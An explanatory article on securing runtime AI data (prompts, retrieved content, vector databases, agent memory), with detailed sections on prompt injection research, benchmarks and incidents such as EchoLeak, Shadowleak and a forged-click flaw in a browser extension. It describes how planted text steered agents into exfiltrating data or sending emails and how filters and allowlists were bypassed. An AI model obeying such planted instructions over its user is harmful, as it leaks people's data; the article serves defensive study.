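# Security of runtime AI data: prompts, retrieved content, vector databases and agent memory

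## What runtime AI data is and how a model uses it

Runtime AI data is the data that a deployed language model reads or accumulates in use. It includes the questions people type, the documents and emails that software fetches to help answer them, the databases that hold those documents in searchable form, the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions, and saved conversations. Training data, by contrast, is used before release to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Reading runtime data doesn't change the weights, but it does affect the output, because a language model computes each output from the text it is given.

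This data matters for security because someone who can write to it may be able to steer the model, and someone who can read it may learn things its owner meant to keep private.

### One request through an office assistant

Suppose a manufacturing company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email, search company documents, send messages and remember things about them. Maya, who works in purchasing, types a request about a supplier: "When will Harlow deliver the pumps? Email the date to Tom." That text is her user prompt. Similar assistants are already on sale. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and anything the user attaches among the sources for its office assistant.

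Before Maya types anything, software splits the company's documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. The model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings, usually with the source passages and details such as who may open the file. Microsoft's documentation of the index behind Copilot describes searches across billions of embeddings. These searches can find a relevant passage even when its wording differs from the query. For example, a search for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers related words such as "excited" and "amazed".

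When Maya's prompt arrives, the software computes an embedding for it too and asks the vector database for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. It treats two lists of numbers as arrows from the same starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If embeddings had only two numbers, Maya's query might sit at (3, 4), a passage from the pump contract at (4, 3) and a passage from the holiday policy at (12, −5). The lengths are then 5, 5 and 13. The contract scores (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, where the highest possible score is 1. The holiday policy scores (3×12 − 4×5) / (5×13) = 16/65, or about 0.25, so the contract passage comes back first.

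The score measures only similarity of content. A false passage about pump deliveries can score as high as a true one, and the formula does not include who wrote the passage.

A careful system also checks permissions at this point. Copilot's main index covers the whole organization, but according to Microsoft it returns a document only to users who already have access to it. Answering with passages retrieved from a document store is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Microsoft uses the broader term "grounding" for any way of connecting a response to real information.

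The software now assembles the context window, the sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that a model reads before it produces its next output. For Maya's request, the window might start with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a description of the available tools. Notes from memory, any earlier turns of the conversation, the contract passages and Maya's own sentence would follow. Markers may separate these parts, but the model receives them as one run of text and cannot reliably keep information in that text from acting as instructions. The window can be large; Anthropic, an AI company, documents sizes of 200,000 and 1 million tokens for its coding agent, Claude Code. Whatever the software leaves out of the window cannot affect the output, so the output depends a good deal on which passages the search picks.

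The contract gives a delivery date of June 3, but Maya's assistant can look for later news because it is an agent, a language model that can call tools over several steps. A tool call is structured text in the model's output that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a mailbox search for "Harlow". Ordinary software outside the model picks up the call, runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer sequence. The search finds a message from Harlow's sales desk that moves delivery to June 17, and the model's next output is a second tool call, which sends Tom the new date. Text from someone outside the company determined what the assistant did, as Maya wanted in this case.

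Copilot's documented sequence is similar. Copilot receives the user's prompt, consults the index and other work data, and sends a modified prompt to the language model. After the model responds, Copilot consults the index again for post-processing, then returns the reply along with any command for the app.

Before the session ends, Maya's assistant may save a note that the pumps are now due on June 17 and that Tom wants to hear about changes. This is agent memory, information an agent saves in one session and reads back in later ones. Designs vary, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one in detail. As it works, the model writes four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing projects, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. The notes are plain text files on the user's machine, with an index file that lists them. At the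 start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less. The model opens the notes themselves only when it needs them for a task. A note can therefore affect a session weeks later, and that session may produce new notes.

Finally, the system keeps the interaction history, which consists of Maya's prompt, the tool calls with their results, and the reply. History and memory look alike on disk, but Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period, while memory files stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. An old transcript usually goes unused until someone reopens it, whereas the memory index is loaded into the context window in every session.

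### The row in the AI Defense Matrix

The label "Runtime AI Data" comes from the AI Defense Matrix, a free grid for sorting the defenses of AI systems. Its makers are Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu, who had created the Cyber Defense Matrix for security products in general a decade earlier. In a post for the training organization SANS, Zeltser said they made the grid because, after a day among the vendors at the RSAC 2026 security conference, it was impossible to tell which pitches matched controls that a security program needed. The grid's columns are six functions from the US standards agency NIST (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and its rows are eight classes of AI asset.

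Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* lists six kinds of data in its runtime row: user prompts, inference inputs, RAG content, vector database content, persistent agent memory and interaction history. Inference means running a trained model, so "inference inputs" can include anything else the model receives at that point, such as the result of Maya's mailbox search.

*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, groups prompts, which matter for a few seconds, with the contents of vector databases, which can last for years. The grouping follows from two tests applied to every row. An asset class gets a row only if defending it takes something specific to AI, beyond ordinary security practice, and two assets share a row when the same team defends both with the same tools. By these tests, the database software belongs elsewhere, though an earlier version of the row covered both the software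 and the contents.

Several other parts of Maya's assistant also fall outside the row:

| Part of the office assistant | Row in the matrix | What sets it apart from runtime data |
|---|---|---|
| Texts used to train or fine-tune the model | Training Data | They change the weights |
| The model's weights | AI Model | They stay fixed while Maya works |
| The system prompt | AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | The developer writes it in advance, as part of the application |
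| The credential that opens Maya's mailbox | AI Agent Identities | It grants access, and the model has no need to read it |
| The vector database software | AI-Workload Platforms | It holds the content but is not the content |
| The connection that carries prompts and tool calls | AI Traffic | It is the path that the data takes |

The same text can move from one category to another. If a provider later trained a model on Maya's chats, the copies would become training data. Microsoft rules this out for the foundation models behind Copilot. Memory remains when the model changes, and Zeltser and Yu point out that memory-poisoning attacks therefore "survive model swaps". A company can replace the model under its assistant and still leave a planted note in memory.

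Zeltser and Yu considered giving prompts their own row in the grid, but instead put user prompts under runtime data and system prompts under the orchestration tools. The split depends on who writes and maintains the prompts, not on how the model reads them, since both kinds end up in one context window.

### When a configuration file works as memory

That distinction is hardest to apply to files that people write as settings but an agent loads as text. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and developers fill it with build commands, naming conventions and standing rules. The file does not clearly belong with the configuration settings in Zeltser's row for orchestration tools, because Anthropic describes it and the model's own notes as two "complementary memory systems" and warns that the model treats both as context, not as enforced configuration. Claude Code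 delivers the file as a user message after the system prompt. A user can also ask the model to add a line to CLAUDE.md, in which case the agent is writing its own instructions.

Zeltser and Yu do not classify such files by name, but their second test offers a way to do so. If a team keeps its CLAUDE.md under version control and reviews each change, the same people protect it in the same way as source code, so it belongs with the orchestration tools. Notes that the agent writes for itself on one machine get no such review, so they belong with runtime data. A CLAUDE.md that the agent edits without anyone checking is effectively memory. Settings that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output, such as a block on a certain command, are more clearly configuration.

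A single attack can cross the boundaries between these classes. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. After a developer copied a code repository and approved the installation of a dependency, malicious text reached both the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks configuration, which controls commands that run automatically at fixed points. Claude Code then placed user memories inside the system prompt, so text that originated as runtime data became part of the system prompt. Anthropic closed that path in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The matrix is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible for each class than for predicting where an attack will stop. Zeltser told SANS readers that its two makers were "not certain" they had grouped the eight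 classes the right way.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Security work on runtime data protects two properties. Integrity concerns whether the data can make the model do something its user did not want. Confidentiality concerns who can read the data.

The first risk is to integrity. If the email from Harlow's sales desk had also told the assistant to forward the pump contract to an unfamiliar address, and the assistant had done so, that would have been prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied as data changes what the model does, against the intent of its user or developer. More specifically, it would have been indirect prompt injection, because the text came from content the model fetched rather than from Maya's typing. An attacker might instead slip a document with a false delivery date into the company's files for a later search to find. This is poisoning, which means planting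 content in a store so that it causes errors when a model retrieves it.

Confidentiality can fail without an attacker. If someone left a personnel folder open to all staff, a search on Maya's behalf might bring back a passage from a colleague's pay review, even though the model was only answering her question. In the forwarded contract example, both properties fail because the injected line caused the leak. Exfiltration is moving private data to a place the attacker can read, and an agent that reads outside email and can also send messages has all the capabilities needed for it.

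The two need separate defenses. A permission check like Copilot's determines whether Maya may read a document. Harlow's email passes this check because Harlow sent it to her, but her right to read it doesn't determine whether its text should direct her assistant. A filter that removes planted instructions would not block the pay review.

The usual names for these risks come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of security problems. Its 2026 Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, released in August, ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives a wider definition of prompt injection than the one above. It includes any input that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user who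 means no harm. Prompt injection is mainly an integrity risk. Sensitive information disclosure, ranked second, is the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorized channel, which makes it the main confidentiality category.

The ninth-ranked category, vector and embedding weaknesses, is named for a technology and covers both properties. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions poisoned retrieval results and customers of a shared system who can infer things about one another's documents. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, adds embedding inversion, in which an attacker recovers much of a source text from the list of numbers that represents it.

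The fourth name, memory and context poisoning (ASI06), comes from a separate OWASP list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It is an integrity problem whose effects last long after the first interaction. An example would be a false note about Harlow in the assistant's memory. Zeltser and Yu map all four categories to the runtime row, although their May 2026 version had left out sensitive information disclosure.

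For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents, and the two disagreed about the top entry, prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not make the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts were overestimating the danger. Tests and documented attacks are needed to distinguish between these explanations.

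## Prompt injection and why models obey text meant as data

Prompt injection, the attack at the top of OWASP's list, got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. One prompt asked for a French translation of a short text, but the text told the model to ignore that request and write a taunt instead. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, Simon Willison (2022) called this a security exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name.

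People building products on GPT-3 wrote an instruction, such as a request for a translation, and added the user's text to the end, so the model received a single string. Willison, a software developer, saw the danger in this. The problem looked like SQL injection, a database attack that programmers know how to prevent, and Willison hoped for a similar fix but lost that hope within the week. "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*.

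Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often such tricks worked. The paper tested 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, combining each with user text that told GPT-3 to abandon its task. In the main setup, the model printed a string of the attacker's choice 58.6% of the time. With the best wording tested, it revealed the developer's prompt 23.6% of the time. The smallest version of GPT-3 printed the attacker's string in only 13.8% of attempts, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions of any kind. These rates are now out of date, but they suggest that the problem did not disappear as models improved because the attack relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which is also what makes it useful.

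In these experiments the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone else. An application that fetches web pages or emails puts strangers' text into the context window, so a stranger can attack a user without access to the user's account. The paper demonstrated this with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. If a user opened a web page with the chat sidebar on, instructions on the page that were invisible to a human reader could steer the model. An attacker could also send the text by email, hide it in an image or in imported code, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. A short injection could direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

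*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the malicious text is in the user's own prompt, from indirect prompt injection, where it comes from an outside source. A direct attacker usually targets the developer and needs access to the application, while an indirect attacker usually targets the user and needs only to write something that the application will read.

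### A definition with two tasks

The most widely used formal definition comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. It starts with a target task, the job that the user wants done. The task consists of an instruction *s* and some data *x*. The application joins them end to end, an operation written ⊕, and passes the result to the model *f*:

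normal response = f(s ⊕ x)

The attacker has a different job in mind, the injected task, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. The attacker cannot touch *s* but can change *x*. An attack *A* is any method of combining the three pieces into compromised data:

compromised data = A(x, s′, x′)

response under attack = f(s ⊕ A(x, s′, x′))

The attack succeeds if the application performs the injected task instead of the target task.

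Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring tool. The instruction is to check whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with a programming library, and the data is the applicant's résumé. An applicant without the experience adds an instruction to print "yes", perhaps in white text on a white background. The injected instruction is "print" and the injected data is "yes". For Maya's assistant, the target task is to find the delivery date and send it to Tom, and the data includes Harlow's email. The injected task would be to forward the pump contract.

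The definition lets a tester count successful attacks by checking which of the two tasks the application performed. Liu and colleagues used it to test five attacks against ten models on seven tasks, and found none of ten defenses sufficient. The definition also assumes that somebody can tell the instruction from the data. The application's developer usually can, but the model receives the two already joined by ⊕ and has to infer which is which.

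### One sequence of tokens

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers. This list, called a token embedding, resembles the passage embeddings in a vector database but stands for a single token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instruction or from a stranger's email, so the embedding contains nothing about the token's role.

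Later layers then combine information from different positions in the sequence, so text from every source contributes to the same calculation. Any markers around retrieved text are also tokens in the sequence. A standard model has to infer from context which passages to follow as instructions and which to treat as data. It learns this distinction in training, so an attacker can look for wording that the training did not cover. Developers also train these models to follow instructions, which works against this distinction because an instruction in an email can look much like one from the user.

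Zverev and colleagues tried to mark more clearly which tokens are instructions and which are data. Their method, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by a fixed amount, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The first layer then receives a different embedding for the same word depending on its role. Text inside the data cannot change its own label, but the model still has to learn how to use that label. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect attacks, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder benchmark.

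### How it differs from SQL injection and jailbreaking

Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, an attacker can type a username that contains SQL. The database then runs the attacker's command, which might delete a table. To prevent this, the program can use a parameterized query, which has a blank where the username belongs, and send the username separately. The database then treats the username only as a value, even if it contains SQL.

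Willison had wanted something similar for language models, with separate fields for instructions and data. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the designs then in use. One OpenAI model already had two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks had become dangerous. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a parameterized query only has to enforce an existing distinction. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Filters, special training and markers around data are attempts to add the distinction to a system that lacks it. A complete fix may therefore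 never come, and security teams that expect one will neglect the work of limiting the damage.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If the model will always be open to such tricks, designers should identify the worst misuse of its tools and restrict the tools until they could tolerate that misuse. SQL injection is also a warning. It peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most of them had adopted the fix.

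ASIDE partly answers the NCSC's argument because it carries the label in a separate channel that planted text cannot reach. But some attacks still succeed, which supports the NCSC's main point about the lack of guarantees. Better labels would not fully solve the problem either. A parameterized query works because nobody needs a username to run as a command, but people do want their assistants to act on requests in emails. Even a model that always knew which text was data would still need to decide what that data may influence.

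Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though the literature often blurs the two. A jailbreak gets a model to break its maker's rules, for example by placing a forbidden request inside a fictional scenario. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, while an injection makes ordinary input look like a system-level instruction. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), an account of a public hacking competition, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting, which would cover most injections too.

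A more useful distinction is whose wishes the attack goes against. If Maya talks her assistant into writing malware, she gets what she wanted by getting around the rules of the model's maker. If Harlow's email makes the assistant forward a contract, the assistant does something Maya did not want, but it may break none of its maker's rules, because forwarding a document is ordinary office work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve injection, partly because the injected request is often harmless in itself and wrong only because of who made it.

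### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

The two-task definition is clearest when the injected task is unrelated to the user's, but in many real jobs the two are hard to separate. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the file that explains how to set up the software. The README is data, but it contains commands that the user wants the agent to run. If one of them also uploads the developer's passwords, it is unclear under the definition whether that is an injected task, because following the file was the target task. The answer depends on what the user gave the agent permission to do.

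Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call jobs of this sort context-dependent tasks, because the user has authorized the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. Their examples include following a document's instructions, calling a tool the user has named, filling in a value such as an account number from retrieved data, choosing a branch of an if-then instruction, and calculating something from retrieved figures. Their survey covers 78 papers found up to October 2025, of which 41 propose defenses. By their count, 34 of the 41 defenses cannot support context-dependent tasks, because those defenses treat the user's prompt as the only legitimate source of direction.

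Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentPI, with one attack for each kind of task, and tested eight defenses on it. The better defenses stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool. They were much less effective against attacks that altered a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked legitimate. One of them, Progent, also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks to below 30%. All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The count of 34 defenses is more informative because it depends on how the defenses work.

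Some attacks work without the planted text passing for an instruction. In a demonstration from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a user asked a browser agent to summarize the customer reviews on a web page. The agent mistook planted text on the page for a "Read More" button, but the text carried the identifier of the page's "Buy Now" button, so the agent clicked "Buy Now" instead. A barrier between instructions and data does not address this attack, because the agent confused one kind of data with another.

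### Tampering with the user's own task

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines planted content as an injection, regardless of its wording, when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the paper's main example, an agent settles marketplace disputes. A user asks it to resolve a complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, it has still done the user's task with the expected tool, but the buyer has set the refund amount without the authority to do so. The paper calls this task tampering.

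The same rule separates injection from misinformation. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. If Harlow falsely tells Maya that the pumps will arrive on June 17, that is also misinformation, because the deliveries are its own. But if Harlow's email falsely states that Maya's company has approved a higher price, and the assistant updates the order, that is injection. Detecting misinformation usually takes independent evidence, whereas an agent can resist the price claim by checking who has the right to approve prices.

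The Amazon team released a benchmark of such attacks in November 2026. It has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company assistant that deals with vendors and clients, a bot that maintains an open-source project, and the marketplace. The attackers are ordinary participants, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only where their role allows and do not know the user's exact request. In every case, the user's request either settles the disputed decision or names the record or procedure that does. Two reviewers checked 111 draft cases, and the team revised or discarded those that failed.

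Within each case, the harmful result stays the same, but the planted text gives different reasons for it. The table shows the six kinds of reasons and their average success rates across five models. The last column shows the rates with a filter called DRIFT-isolation, which uses a language model to find and remove injected content before the agent reads it.

| What the planted text targets | Version in the refund case | Success without a defense | Success with the filter |
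|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | Asks for a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Cites a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims the system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | Claims the $899.99 shown leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
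| The current state | Claims the authorized total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defense, 17.0% of all attacks succeeded on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Success rates differed fairly modestly between types of attack until the filter was added. The filter prevented 84% of the successes among attacks that openly asked for the refund, but only about a third among those that misstated the current state and a quarter among those that reinterpreted a record. A false statement about a refund total looks like the rest of the evidence in a dispute, so the filter often had nothing to detect.

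Among the defenses that check tool calls, Progent enforces a policy on which calls the agent may make. Attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time, because the harmful call was one that the task required. CaMeL, which accepts values such as amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, cut the attack success rate to 1.3%. But agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% without a defense.

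These rates assume that the agent reaches the decision the attacker hoped to influence, which a real attacker could not ensure. On the other hand, each request established who had authority, an advantage the agents would often lack in practice. None of the five models was among the strongest available by November 2026.

A fair objection to the definition is that widening "prompt injection" to cover such cases may make the term less useful to engineers. A human clerk who overpays because of a forged policy is a victim of fraud, and we wouldn't normally say the clerk had confused instructions with data. Authority can also be hard to determine. The reviewers agreed on whether the outcome would be harmful for 98.2% of drafts, but on whether the request settled the decision for only 84.7%, even though the drafts were supposed to make that explicit. The choice of definition also affects the low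 incident counts that OWASP found, because a company that pays an inflated refund may well record it as fraud rather than prompt injection.

### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

The Amazon benchmark leaves out cases where the agent cannot tell who has authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on those cases. It draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The paper applies the same five questions to an agent's actions and treats an injection as a false answer to one of them.

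They assume that a useful agent must sometimes act on what other people tell it. An email might request a travel refund and mention that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores every such statement will also ignore genuine approvals. One objection is that taking facts from outsiders is different from taking permission from them. Maya's assistant needs a delivery date from Harlow, but not Harlow's approval for anything. For many jobs, the user's request and the company's own records can determine what is allowed. This objection narrows the problem considerably, though judging by CaMeL's 13.3%, enforcing the distinction in software may still have serious drawbacks.

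The next premise is that an attacker can always invent a context in which the harmful action would be proper. The attacker might forge an earlier message from the user, cite a policy that does not exist, or warn that an important client is about to leave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for reading tasks such as summaries, and an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent any email. A second model wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The most common trick was a forged message from the user, quoted lower in the email thread.

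An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could check for the quoted message, so this result does not show that the forgeries were impossible to detect. The developer's instructions in the test also told the assistant to send emails without asking the user first, which ruled out an obvious precaution. When the attacking model had to rely on persuasion alone, without inventing quotes or agreements, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, although some of those attacks broke the rule against invented agreements.

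Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, records and questions to the user can settle individual cases. Their third premise is that no set of checks will cover everything, because each check handles only some claims and an attacker can keep inventing others. But a company can list the actions that would do serious harm, such as paying money or sending files outside the company, and require verified approval for each, without verifying every claim in an email. The attacker's story then matters much less. This works less well when the harm lies in the wording of a permitted message, or when the user has been vague about what the agent may do.

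Users can partly fix the problem of vague instructions by stating limits explicitly. In another of their experiments, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email combined a request that the agent had authority to carry out with one that would send information outside the organization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

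The last step is a theorem. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made all its checks. In one, the request is genuine and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and it should not. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. Its two error rates are then tied together:

P(acts on the attack) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

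An agent that acts one time in ten will carry out 10% of these attacks and refuse 90% of the genuine requests that look the same. However often it acts, at least one of the two error rates will be 50% or more.

The proof is sound, but the argument depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not prove they exist in every deployment, and that an additional check can separate the two situations in a pair. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy. The theorem also does not show how often an attacker could produce one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that about 3.4% of attempts to impersonate an authority or the user succeeded in a large public competition.

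The two errors can also have very different consequences. In the theorem, an agent "refuses" whenever it does not act at once, even if it only stops to ask. If Maya's assistant checks with her before sending a contract to an unfamiliar address and the request is genuine, the check counts as an error, but she loses only a few seconds. The harm is greater if the assistant asks so often that she starts approving requests without reading them.

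## Prompt injection in deployed products and on the open web

OWASP's experts rank prompt injection first even though few incidents are publicly known, so it matters what counts as an incident. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product under controlled conditions and usually tell its maker. In an attempt, someone plants text where a stranger's AI system may read it, and often nobody else learns whether a system followed it. Confirmed harm means a victim lost data or money because an assistant followed the text.

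Headlines do not always make clear which of these happened. For example, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint on a summarizer with no defenses.

### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration against a product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything.

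*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker's email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as a project. Copilot's search then retrieves the email along with internal documents, and all of this text enters one context window. The email contains instructions for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in the window and write them into a web address, which Copilot then includes in its answer as the location of an image. The program that displays the answer automatically tries to load the image and in doing so sends the address, including the private details, to the attacker's server.

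Microsoft had defenses at several of these points, and the attack had to get around each one. A classifier checked incoming content for injections, but Aim Labs phrased the email as a request to its human reader. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but missed one standard way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used. The display program loaded images only from an approved list of domains, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the attack sent its image request through Teams.

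Copilot's permission check did not prevent the leak, because the employee was entitled to read everything that Copilot retrieved. Copilot could not send email by itself, but displaying the answer was enough to get the data out.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on June 11.

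Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the attack email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the product was real, but there is no known victim.

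Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of the earlier cases, a February 2024 flaw in Copilot. An email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak used an image instead, which removed the need for a click.

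A related demonstration called Shadowleak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find private information in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address that included it. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the stolen data did not pass through the user's computer, and the request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

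### A forged click

An attacker can also misuse an agent without writing any text for it. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, lets the Claude model work in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that other extensions could give Claude instructions through Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Anthropic responded by making Claude for Chrome accept only nine fixed tasks from the site, each with a prewritten prompt. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

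The extension starts one of these tasks when it detects a click on a particular button on claude.ai. As The Hacker News (2026) reported in July, researchers at Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, even though browsers mark clicks that come from scripts. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore create the button, forge a click on it and start the Gmail task.

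By default, the user would still have to approve the task before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task would run at once. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. It told Anthropic about the problem on May 21. The Hacker News later unpacked the July 7 version of the extension and found the same code. There was no patch as of July 14.

Manifold's label for the flaw, indirect prompt injection, fits poorly because Anthropic wrote the prompt and the attacker adds nothing to it. The only false input is the click, which the extension treats as the user's request for the task. A filter for malicious wording would find nothing, and a model trained to resist injections would receive a normal request. Manifold reproduced the problem with three Claude models. The flaw can be fixed in ordinary software, and Manifold proposes one line of code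 that rejects clicks made by scripts.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Several groups have searched the web for planted instructions to find out what attackers attempt outside these demonstrations. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described examples that Forcepoint had found on live sites. The same month, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages in each monthly snapshot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) used the same archive and gives the most detailed count. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, examined two campaigns closely.

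| Study | Sample and method | What the injections sought | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Detections in the company's own telemetry, with no total given | Irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%), approval of banned content (9.5%) | None reported |
| Sewani | Ten examples from live sites, found by searching for four known phrases | Payments, deletion of files, an API key, web traffic, refusals to answer | No victim identified |
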